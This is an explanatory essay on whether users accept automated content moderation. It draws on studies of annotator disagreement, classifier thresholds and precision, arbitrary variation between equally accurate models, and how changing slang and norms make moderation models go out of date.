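# Trust in Automated Content Moderation: Ambiguous Content, Changing Norms and User Acceptance

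## How automated moderation works and what it means to accept its decisions

Content moderation means reviewing what people post on an online platform and deciding whether to keep, restrict or remove it. Early internet forums had administrators who knew their members, but large platforms receive far too many posts for people to review each one. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning systems are now the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a phased move towards even more automation.

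In an automated decision, software removes, restricts or keeps a post or an account before any person has judged the case. Critics doubt that users will accept such decisions when the rules are vague, a post is ambiguous, or a community's expectations are changing. Assessing that doubt requires knowing what the software does with a post and what it would mean for a user to "accept" the result.

### One comment, from rule to appeal

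Suppose Ana runs her first half-marathon and posts her time. Her friend Ben replies, "Pathetic. My grandmother is faster, and she died in 2009." Ana laughs, but the platform has a rule against content that demeans other users. What happens to the comment?

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes systems that match from systems that predict. A matching system computes a digital fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of forbidden items. This works well on copies. In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, users tried to upload the attacker's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and the company automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. But nobody has written Ben's sentence before, so a matching system has nothing to compare it with, and the platform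 needs a system that predicts.

Most of the work goes into preparing for that prediction. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, describes the traditional process. Policy staff write a general rule and then more detailed guidelines. Human annotators use the guidelines to label thousands of old posts, for instance as "demeaning" or "not demeaning". Engineers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely each new post is to break the rule. Annotators sometimes disagree about the same post, which makes the labels inconsistent. When policy staff revise the guidelines, relabelling the old posts is often impractical, so the classifier may keep learning from labels based on the earlier version.

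*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy itself and must infer it from what the forbidden posts among its labelled examples have in common. This inference can go badly wrong. Perspective, a public tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw for scoring "toxic" comments, was trained on Wikipedia discussion pages labelled by crowd workers. Gorwa and his co-authors report that after its release in 2017, users found it rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and the phrase "I love führer" 3%. Later models handle context better, but a score is still an estimate of how the annotators would have labelled the post, and it can be no better than their labels.

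Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes it, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to human reviewers. The enforcement system acts when the model's score is above a set threshold. Suppose Ben's comment scores 0.83. A platform that removes everything above 0.95 and sends everything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person puts the comment in the queue for human review, while a platform that removes everything above 0.8 deletes it within seconds.

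Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that annotators would label 83% of all posts scoring 0.83 as violations. If the platform removes 1,000 such posts, about 170 of them did not break the rules. The precision of these removals, the share that were correct, is 83%. A higher threshold removes fewer jokes but leaves up more real abuse. The wording of the rule does not determine the threshold, so the company chooses one, and it may choose different thresholds for different harms. Facebook said in 2018 that it automatically removed posts as terrorist propaganda only at very high confidence and sent most of the rest to specialists, with the highest scores first in the queue. Gorwa and colleagues remark that outsiders did not know what rate of false positives the company considered tolerable.

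If the low threshold is used and Ben's comment is removed, he should receive a notice. According to the Center for User Rights, a German advocacy project, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online platforms that remove or restrict a user's content to give their reasons and explain what the user can do about it. The act also forbids platforms to decide the resulting complaints solely by automated means. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a European Parliament question from January 2026, concerns how the European Commission reviews and enforces that prohibition. If Ben complains, then, a person should have some part in the decision. That decision can also affect the classifier, since Meta trains its technology on its reviewers' decisions. Ben's comment could become a training example of a harmless insult or a harmful one, depending on whether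 the reviewer restores it.

### When a language model reads the rule

A newer method, LLM moderation, does not need the labelled examples. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) takes the written policy and the post together and judges whether the post breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, works this way and returns its reasoning along with its verdict. For Ben's comment, the reasoning might include the absurdity of the exaggeration and, if the platform also supplied Ana's reply, the fact that she answered with a laughing emoji.

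Language models appeal to platforms with changing rules because staff can alter a model's behaviour by editing a sentence in the policy it is given, whereas altering a classifier requires them to collect new labels and retrain it. If a platform decides to allow friendly banter, for example, it can add that to the policy the same day.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its language model, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform receives. The company itself uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the slower model then examines. Scores and thresholds therefore remain in use alongside language models, and may determine which posts those models examine.

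The wording of the policy also matters more than it did before. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 user requests to a music platform's playlist generator, which moderators had labelled by category of violation. They gave the model GPT-4o-mini the same policies in several styles. One version differed from the original in its punctuation and another was more concise. Average accuracy was practically identical, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but the two versions produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that checked only the average would miss this, and a user in Ben's position could lose a comment because somebody had changed the policy's punctuation. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when they used it, and playlist requests are very different from quarrels between runners, so the size of the effect in a current system is an open question. I still expect small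 changes in wording to change some verdicts, particularly in borderline cases.

Neumann and colleagues worry that a platform does not fully control what its moderation model is told to do, because the model's developer has written instructions that take priority over the platform's policy. They also doubt that platforms can adapt as quickly as the one-sentence edit suggests, because someone has to write, evaluate and try out the new wording before it goes live.

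### What exactly is unclear about Ben's comment

People who say that moderation is hard "because of context" may mean any of several difficulties, which need different solutions. Ben's comment can illustrate each of them if the rest of the situation stays the same.

Ambiguous content is content that informed people read differently, or judge differently under the same rule. One member of the running group takes the comment as affection. Another, who also knows both friends, thinks that Ana's laugh was forced and that Ben meant the comment a little. They have the same rule and the same facts but reach different conclusions. More information about the friendship might narrow their disagreement but would not necessarily end it. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn give a cross-cultural example in *Inside content moderation* (2025). The "OK" hand sign expresses approval in the United States but is offensive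 in Brazil. They also concede that people cannot always interpret such nuances clearly either.

Now suppose everybody agrees that Ben was joking and that Ana enjoyed it. The moderator may still be unable to decide, because the rule forbids content that "demeans" people and does not say whether a joke between friends can demean. The rule is vague, meaning that its wording does not settle borderline cases. Knowing more about Ana and Ben would not help. Somebody has to rewrite the rule or decide by precedent what it covers.

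The third possibility is that the norm has changed since the classifier was trained. A norm is a community's shared expectation about acceptable behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down. Last year the running group routinely traded insults. Then a new member left after a week of mockery, and the group has since come to expect encouragement. Ben's comment and the written rule are the same as before, but most members now think his joke is out of place. A classifier trained on last year's labels will let it through. Drift is a change in language, norms or rules that happens after a platform has trained or configured its system and makes the system's decisions less apt. It affects even simple tools. Gorwa and colleagues note that lists of banned words are hard to keep current as norms develop and users learn to evade them with altered spellings.

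These difficulties often occur together, and a vague rule makes changing norms harder to notice because its old wording can be read to cover the new expectation. It is still useful to ask which difficulty caused a particular failure.

### Accepting a decision and trusting the system

The terms for users' reactions are also easy to confuse. Trust is the willingness to rely on the moderator's decisions, and researchers usually measure it with survey questions. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the decision-maker has the right to decide. A user can hold this belief and still dislike a decision, just as a footballer may think the referee wrong about a penalty without questioning the referee's right to make the call. Acceptance is the behaviour of going along with a decision, whether or not one agrees with it. Perceived fairness can concern the result or the way the moderator reached it.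 Researchers call the second kind procedural justice, which is the feeling of having been heard, treated neutrally and respectfully, and given reasons. Outcome agreement is the match between the decision and what the user would have decided.

Ben can have some of these without the others. The platform removes his comment, and he thinks the removal is silly. He also knows that an appeal will take days, that Ana has already seen the joke, and that by then nobody will be reading the thread, so he does nothing. He has accepted the decision, but he does not trust the system. From now on he sends his jokes to Ana by private message, where he expects no software to flag them by mistake. The platform's records show one removal and no appeal, which a manager could mistake for a sign that Ben was satisfied.

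A user can also trust the system in general and still contest one of its decisions. She might have watched it remove spam for years, and appeal against a removal because she expects the platform to correct it. The number of appeals is therefore poor evidence of how much users trust the system, and surveys about trust don't reliably show what people will tolerate. Many arguments about "user acceptance" shift between trust and tolerance without distinguishing them.

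### The claim and where it comes from

The claim examined here is that users will not accept automated moderation when the content is ambiguous, the rules are vague, or the community's norms are changing. The claim appears in several sources, but not always in the same form.

Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of online platforms, makes the most general objection to automated moderation in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020). Companies often justify automation by saying that they have too many posts to moderate any other way. Gillespie replies that even if effective automation were possible, "it is not clear that we should" adopt it. Because this objection does not depend on the error rate, a more accurate classifier would not resolve it.

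In the same year, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach raised similar objections about transparency, justice and de-politicisation. On transparency, they point out that users can rarely tell whether or how far an automated judgment contributed to a removal, and that companies keep their databases of prohibited content closed even to vetted researchers. On justice, they argue that a perfectly accurate classifier would still treat groups unequally, because it has to apply one definition of offence over others. If the platform's definition counts mock insults as abuse, people who show affection that way will lose more posts, even if the system makes no technical errors. On de-politicisation, they argue that deciding who counts as a terrorist or what counts as hate is a political act, and that people may stop arguing about it when software does it smoothly in the background. They compare this to spam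 filtering, which now works so well that hardly anyone asks who defined spam.

The most direct statement about changing norms comes from Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), whose experiment in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* examined how people judge human and automated moderators. In a passage quoted in a Cornell University press release on Newswise, they write that even an effective AI would leave a need for human moderators, because "rules in community are constantly changing, and cultural contexts differ." This remark concerns the implications of the work. The experiment varied who moderated a comment and how clear the comment was, but did not test how changing a community's rules affects trust.

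In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) write, citing Ozanne's team, that users are more likely to question the fairness and accountability of AI moderators when content is inherently unclear. Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation must allow for changing definitions and contexts, and that language models, which learn from past language, should only assist people in deciding. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict, notes that researchers know little about whether users understand and accept algorithmic decisions. It also describes frustration and lack of acceptance as common among users whose content has been moderated, but this does not show whether they objected to automated moderation or to losing their posts.

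Gillespie and Gorwa's group were mainly asking how platforms ought to govern speech. Whether users will in fact go along with automated decisions is a separate, empirical question, and a person can think Gillespie right about the first while expecting most users to shrug like Ben. To get from these worries to a prediction about users, the argument needs roughly the following steps:

1. Many of the posts that platforms must decide on are ambiguous or fall under vague rules, so that informed people disagree about the right decision.
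2. Norms and rules change faster than platforms update their systems, which adds decisions that the community would once have endorsed and no longer does.
3. Users think worse of a decision because a machine made it, over and above any disagreement with the result.
4. Reasons, a chance to be heard and a working appeal do not repair the damage.
5. Human moderators would win more acceptance for decisions on the same posts.

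Evidence can support or undermine each step separately. The first step alone is not an argument against machines, since Ana's friends would also disagree about a human moderator's decision. The second is partly a matter of engineering and staffing, and its strength depends on how quickly a platform can revise a prompt or retrain a classifier. Only the third concerns the machine itself. If the fourth is false, users lack a remedy for mistakes, which a platform could provide while leaving the initial decision to software.

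The fifth step is the easiest to forget. Critics tend to compare the software with an attentive moderator who knows the community. A small running group may have such a person, but on a platform with billions of posts, the realistic alternative is often a contractor in another country who has never heard of Ana or Ben, or no review at all.

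## Why ambiguous content leaves many users in disagreement with any decision

Suppose a platform asks ten annotators who have read the same rule whether Ben's comment about Ana's half-marathon demeans her. Six say yes and four say no. The engineers need one label per comment to train their classifier, so they store the majority's answer, "demeaning". The stored label doesn't show that four annotators disagreed.

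According to *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), developers of classifiers for toxic comments, misinformation and similar content usually collect several opinions on each post and reduce them to a single "ground truth" label. They train the model on these labels, then test it on other posts labelled the same way. A classifier that removes Ben's comment passes this test, even though four in ten annotators think the removal is wrong.

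The platform could sometimes avoid the split by writing a better rule. A sentence that expressly covers or exempts jokes between friends would probably bring some of the ten annotators into agreement. But Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving hate-speech annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement, and another in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

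The finished classifier may also fail to show that people disagreed. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a test of low-cost moderation models, found that the main model's confidence barely tracked human disagreement and that the model could be confidently one-sided about sarcastic and coded comments that divided human raters. Perspective, the older toxicity scorer, tracked the raters' disagreement better. A score of 0.95 for Ben's comment therefore does not necessarily mean that 95% of annotators would call it demeaning.

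### The least possible disagreement

Let *p* be the share of users who would keep a post. If the platform keeps it, the decision contradicts the other 1 − *p*. If the platform removes it, the decision contradicts *p*. A removal applies to everybody, so the platform has to choose one of the two, and the smaller share is the least disagreement it can achieve on that post. Over *n* posts, the least possible disagreement is the average of these smaller shares:

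D = (1/*n*) × Σ min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Four of the ten annotators would keep Ben's comment, so *p* is 0.4. Removing it contradicts 40% of them and keeping it contradicts 60%, so any decision contradicts at least 40%. Each post contributes its minimum to the average, from 0% when everybody would keep the post to 50% when people are evenly divided.

The minimum depends only on users' opinions. A more accurate classifier cannot lower it, and neither can a human moderator, who also has to keep or remove the comment. It can change if opinions change, for instance because users learn that Ana laughed. A platform can also avoid it by not making the same decision for everyone, for example by letting each user choose how much rudeness to see. The formula gives every contradicted opinion the same weight, whether it belongs to a passer-by who barely cares or to Ben, who has lost his comment.

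Gordon and colleagues measured a limit of this kind on older data. They first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, because annotators sometimes misread questions or contradict themselves. One of their datasets, from Jigsaw, had 1.8 million comments with four to ten ratings each, including 100,696 repeat ratings in which annotators judged the same comment again. If an annotator departs from her usual answer with probability *q*, two of her answers will differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so *q* can be calculated from the rate of changed answers. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, 29.1% of repeat answers differed, which makes *q* about 0.18. Removing the expected slips turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, which still leaves a large minority.

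Gordon and colleagues then tested an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It scores 1.0 on every measure in the conventional test. When they compared its answers with the annotators' individual opinions instead, its ROC AUC was 0.73. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best published model for the task had reported 0.95 on the conventional test, so developers could easily have thought the problem was nearly solved.

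The oracle's recall was 0.49, meaning that the majority had outvoted about half of all individual judgments that a comment was toxic. By contrast, people rarely disagree about which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "java" means coffee, and an oracle for that task matched individual annotators 99.7% of the time.

The classifiers of 2021 are long out of date, but the oracle's limit came from disagreement among annotators, so a newer model faces the same limit wherever people still disagree as much. However, most current policies are more specific than the question those annotators answered, "Is this toxic?", and a detailed policy might reduce disagreement.

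### Ten comments, 863 users

A more recent study, *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), compares users' decisions with those of software and professional moderators on the same comments. The data come from the comment sections of AOL, an American news portal, which run on software from OpenWeb. OpenWeb emailed registered users, and 863 took part without pay. They read real comments in random order and decided whether each should stay on the website.

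Barnoy analysed ten of the comments, two from each of five categories: violence, doxxing (exposing somebody's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. These ten comments received 8,588 judgments, not counting skipped answers. OpenWeb's AI system and its paid moderators had already handled the same comments during routine moderation.

Users would have kept the comments in 66.1% of judgments. They agreed with the AI system in 64.7% and with the professional moderators in 54.3%. Among individual users, 523 agreed more often with the AI system, 118 more often with the professionals, and 222 equally often with both.

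Barnoy's figures for individual comments can be used to calculate the smallest possible share of users who would disagree with a decision on each one. The table orders the comments by the share of users who would keep them. Its last column gives the share who would disagree with a decision that follows the majority.

| Comment | Users who would keep it | AI system | Professional moderator | Least possible disagreement |
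|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing, first | 90.9% | publish | publish | 9.1% |
| Personal attack, first | 83.0% | publish | publish | 17.0% |
| Violence, first | 82.4% | publish | publish | 17.6% |
| Doxxing, second | 77.7% | publish | block | 22.3% |
| Sexually explicit, first | 66.6% | publish | block | 33.4% |
| Hate speech, first | 58.0% | publish | block | 42.0% |
| Personal attack, second | 56.4% | hold | block | 43.6% |
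| Violence, second | 50.5% | hold | block | 49.5% |
| Hate speech, second | 50.3% | hold | publish | 49.7% |
| Sexually explicit, second | 45.4% | publish | publish | 45.4% |

The last column averages 33.0%, so even a moderator who always sided with the majority would have contradicted a third of the judgments, or about three of the ten comments for the average user. The AI system contradicted 35.3% (3,034 of 8,588). This was only slightly above the lowest possible rate because the four comments on which it went against the majority were split no more widely than 56 to 44. The professionals contradicted 45.7%.

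The AI system's good result does not show that it captured users' views well. A moderator who left all ten comments up would have done better, contradicting 33.9% of the judgments. The users in this survey were lenient, and the AI system was more lenient than the professionals. Users had low agreement with both. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.19 between users and the AI system and 0.09 between users and professionals, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

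Users justified 38.2% of their decisions to keep a comment by saying it was not toxic, and another 34.8% by saying it was toxic, but not toxic enough to remove. Interpreting the comment more accurately would not resolve the disagreement for this second group, because they object to where the moderator draws the line. Age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site explained very little about which users agreed with each other, so a platform could not easily sort them into groups with predictable preferences.

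The study has several limits. OpenWeb ran the survey itself, with advice from Barnoy, and covered modest research expenses. Ten comments, two per category, are too few to show that users generally tolerate doxxing more than hate speech. Participants saw only the text, without the thread, the author's name or the news article. With a comment like Ben's, they would not have seen Ana's laughing reply.

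The AI outcome was also provisional. "Publish" meant that the comment went up and a professional checked it afterwards, while "hold" meant that it waited for a person's approval. A company can more safely use a lenient setting when somebody checks the result. Finally, the participants did not know what the software or the professionals had decided, so their answers measure only agreement with the outcome, not how they would have reacted to learning that a machine had made the decision.

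Even so, the result is relevant to the idea that people would accept decisions more readily from human moderators than from software. On these ten comments, the human moderators' judgments differed more from the users' than the software's did.

### How common such splits are

Barnoy's comments were chosen as examples of incivility, so they can't be used to estimate how often moderators face a divided public. Reddit's moderation logs give a better idea. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million removals and approvals from 24 Reddit communities over the five years ending in November 2022. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment or post.

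Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated moderator, and many of these had little to do with ambiguity. Reddit's bots often act on word lists. One bot used a list of racist terms that included "europoor", so it removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" and described the user's plan to keep some body fat until spring. Anyone reading the comment can see the mistake. Alipour and colleagues found that when a person had overruled a bot, the text usually indicated the final decision fairly clearly.

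Language models did worse on cases where human moderators had contradicted each other. The best of the six tested, a version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions and about 0.51 on disputed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the sample was balanced between removals and approvals. Trolling, where the moderator has to guess what the writer intended, made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. The models had each community's rules but not the surrounding conversation, and a model with more context might well do better. Stronger models also now exist. But the test treated the last moderator's decision as the right answer, and a model can fail to predict that decision without having misunderstood anything.

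The one-in-seven figure could overstate or understate how common disagreement is. Most of the communities were political or otherwise contentious, and all had volunteered to publish their logs, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere. But a case counts as disputed only if a second moderator looks at it and acts, so any disagreement isn't counted when one moderator decides alone.

Ordinary posts are much less divisive. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by its own policy and found only 2.7% unsafe. The full study covered 4,000 posts, half of which were posts Bluesky had already moderated or posts that closely resembled them. The two researchers who labelled all 4,000 agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81.

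Most posts are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone wants to remove a photograph of a meal, for example. The least possible disagreement, averaged over all posts, would therefore be close to zero. Disagreement is concentrated in the small share of posts near the boundary of a rule, but on a platform with billions of posts, that share still affects a great many people.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

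Several tests show that when people disagree about a comment like Ben's, a platform cannot count on different models to treat it the same way.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model they could find. For 34% of the test posts, at least one of these versions classified the post as toxic and another did not. If Ben's comment were among those posts, whether it stayed up could depend on the random seed alone.

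Gomez and colleagues overstate this when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases. The more versions researchers train, the more likely it is that some pair will disagree about a given post. Where the versions were divided, the typical split was about 86 to 14, and two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of posts. That last figure is a better estimate of how often a decision would change if the company had launched a different version. Even so, it comes from collections of posts that researchers had built to be difficult, rather than from ordinary posts.

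The model versions' decisions conflicted more often on posts that had also divided human annotators, as one would expect if some posts are hard for everybody. But they also conflicted on some posts where the annotators had been unanimous. Those conflicts came from the training process, and a platform could reduce them, for example by taking a vote among several versions. A platform has no such remedy when users themselves disagree about a post.

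Models from different companies can differ much more. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran 1.3 million sentences through seven systems. The sentences were built from templates that combined 125 groups of people with hostile, neutral or friendly statements. The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. For friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave an average of 0.03. Mistral's scores apparently reflected the mention of the group, and OpenAI's reflected the friendly tone.

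Two systems can score a sentence differently and still reach the same verdict, because each has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's service flagged sentences at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so both would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on the first and 0.7 on the second. They would still disagree on the Klan sentences. The test is also limited because template sentences are much simpler than real posts, and because the researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech. They were measuring each system's default standard, which a platform can partly override with a policy.

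The Bluesky test suggests that a written policy helps. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates. Given the full policy, two models from different developers, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually reached the same decision. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and higher on the other posts.

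The researchers asked the models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When the two models agreed, they cited much the same rules, but in the remaining disagreements their citations diverged. In some cases Gemma called a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen called it safe and cited an exception. The policy contained 177 rules and did not always specify which took priority. Two human moderators could disagree in the same way, and could easily do so over Ben's comment, which fits a rule about demeaning others and might also fit an exception for humour.

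The form of a rule still affects models' verdicts, as Spotify's researchers had found with punctuation in an older model. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean customer-support conversations. Switching a rule between positive and negative wording changed the verdict in 14.1% of cases when the rule was in Korean and 12.1% when it was in English. The models varied widely. On one set of Korean rules, the rate of changes due to sentence structure was 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model. Support conversations differ from social media posts, but a platform that relies on a cheap model should probably expect more of these reversals.

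Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group have adopted for their own use, are a harder test of context because the same word can express hatred or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared several models' labels for such posts with the majority opinion of human annotators. For one slur, models from some families agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict. Models built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than general ones.

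### What an error rate of 0.1% covers

All of this seems hard to reconcile with the very low error rates that platforms publish. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of it. Meta presents this figure as data on the precision of its enforcement, but precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. That share can be low even when wrongful removals are a tiny fraction of all content.

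Some invented round numbers show why. Suppose users produce 200 billion posts in a quarter and the platform wrongly removes 200 million of them, exactly 0.1%. The precision then depends on how many posts it removed altogether:

| Posts removed | Removed wrongly | Wrong removals as a share of all posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 200 million | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 0.1% | 80% |
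| 400 million | 200 million | 0.1% | 50% |

In the last row, half of all removals are mistakes, yet the platform can still report an error rate of 0.1% because the rate also counts billions of posts that nobody would think of removing. Precision would be more useful to a user whose post has just been removed, since she could use it to estimate how likely it is that a removal like hers was wrong.

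The Bluesky sample shows the same effect in real posts. The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, the best model in that test, found about 18 of them and also flagged about 15 posts that the researchers considered safe. Those 15 posts are only 1.5% of the sample, but they are nearly half of the posts the model flagged. Bluesky's own system flagged no safe posts, but it found only 12% of the unsafe ones.

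A rate per post also understates how many people have a bad experience. Someone who posts 100 times in a quarter, with a 0.1% chance of wrongful removal each time, has almost a 10% chance of losing at least one post. Meta's actual rate is lower than 0.1%, and mistakes are unlikely to fall evenly, so some users will face a much smaller risk and others, such as those whose jokes resemble insults, will face a larger one.

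Large changes can also go unnoticed when a company reports its rate only as "less than 0.1%". Meta reports that a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If a platform's usual rate were 0.03%, it could double for the whole quarter and "less than 0.1%" would still be true.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

To count wrongful removals, a company needs a reviewer to recheck a sample of removed posts and decide which ones broke the rules. If Ben's comment is in the sample and the reviewer thinks it is demeaning, the company records a correct removal, and its statistics leave out the four annotators who would have kept the comment.

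*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, a paper from Meta's research division, describes one way to combine several labellers' answers when estimating how common violations are. The company sends likely violations to one or more labellers and combines their answers with a classifier's score. The system then estimates how well each labeller performs and produces a single label for each post. This makes sense when labellers disagree because some are careless, but it may count an honest minority opinion as poor work when they disagree because the rule is vague.

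How reviewers interpret a rule can also change the official numbers. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample. The estimate covers violations left on the platform, not wrongful removals, but any count of wrongful removals also depends on reviewers' labels.

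Professional moderators blocked five of Barnoy's ten comments, and whether those removals were correct depends on who judges them. By the professionals' reading of the policy, all five were correct and precision was 100%. But most surveyed users would have kept each of the five, so precision was zero if the majority view is the standard. The only comment that most users wanted to remove was one the professionals had approved.

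This does not mean that platforms should simply follow the majority. More than three quarters of the users would have kept the second doxxing comment, which the professional moderator blocked. The survey did not show them the comment's category, and a reader who does not recognise private information may see nothing wrong with it. The person whose information the comment contains has much more at stake than other readers but gets at most one vote.

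In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) similarly object that majority labels override the labels of minority groups. They propose a classifier that predicts how each annotator would judge a post. The platform then chooses the composition of a "jury", and the jurors' predicted votes decide the case. A platform could, for example, give more seats to people who are usually the targets of a certain kind of abuse. Practitioners in the study chose diverse juries, and their choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

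A jury still has to reach one verdict on Ben's comment, and some users will still think it wrong, just as they would if a human reviewer decided. Unlike a majority label, the jury method explicitly records whose opinions the platform decided to count.

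## How changing norms and rules make automated decisions outdated

Even if all ten annotators had agreed about Ben's comment, some might label it differently a year later, so a classifier trained on unanimous labels can still become outdated.

During that year, a word can gain or lose an offensive meaning, a community can change what it tolerates, and a platform can rewrite its rules. When words or communities change, the software still applies the old meanings and standards. When the platform rewrites a rule, it can sometimes update the software the same day, so the software enforces the new rule before users have adjusted to it.

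### Words that gain or lose an offensive meaning

"Snowflake" still means a flake of snow, but people also use it to insult anyone they consider too easily offended. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) filtered more than 20,000 candidates down to 19 English words that have both harmless and derogatory senses. The everyday words they discuss include "ratchet" and "shill".

Annotators read posts about winter weather and label them harmless, so the classifier learns to treat "snowflake" as harmless. Then the word spreads as an insult. When somebody calls Ana a snowflake for objecting to a joke, the classifier gives the comment a low harm score, and the comment stays up. If the platform responds by banning the word, it starts removing posts about the weather. People still use the old meaning, so the software has to work out which meaning the writer intended.

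Words can also become less offensive, at least among some speakers. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, describe how "bitch" became so ordinary in American English that restaurants and a lip balm now have it in their names. Entertainers also used a common homophobic slur casually in the early 2000s, but it became much less acceptable after the mid-2010s, although some gay people use it among themselves. A classifier trained on labels from 2005 would be too strict about "bitch" and too lenient about the homophobic slur.

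Current systems make many mistakes with reclaimed slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on queer slang, and examples with reclaimed slurs received the most toxic ratings. In *Policy Over Purpose*, WildGuard, a moderation model built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs as harmful. Community members judged about 59% of the 300 test posts to be reclaimed uses. Always answering "reclaimed" would therefore have been right about 59% of the time, and only two of the systems did better, both with definitions added to their instructions.

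Old training data cannot explain all of these mistakes, because some of the reclaimed meanings are decades old and the models have had plenty of opportunity to learn them. The posts often don't show who is speaking to whom. Members of the communities also agreed only weakly about the posts, so a platform would have trouble finding a community norm to update its system to.

### How much accuracy detectors lose over time

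Franzese and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which hate-speech models scored more than 10 to 15% lower on posts from a period far from their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022.

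This looks like a model going out of date, but GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts. The mix of posts had also changed. One small model in the test never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it called nearly everything harmless. If a model calls every post harmless, and a share *p* of the posts really is harmless, its F1 score on harmless posts is:

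F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

That model's score on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. Solving for *p*, the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71%, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

The F1 score on hateful posts falls when they become rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flagged posts. GPT-4o's 2017 results are consistent with it catching 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 31% of harmless ones. At the same rates, it would score about 0.63 on the 2022 mix of posts. The lower share of hateful posts could therefore explain most of the fall from 0.76 to 0.60, even if language had not changed.

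A second experiment better isolates the effect of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", while keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective on 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed more than 10% of their verdicts. A changed verdict may correct a mistake about the original sentence, but a new word with the same meaning should make no difference. Larger models did not consistently change fewer verdicts. Models have improved greatly since then, and Meta (2026) expects its newer systems to keep up with changing slang and code words.

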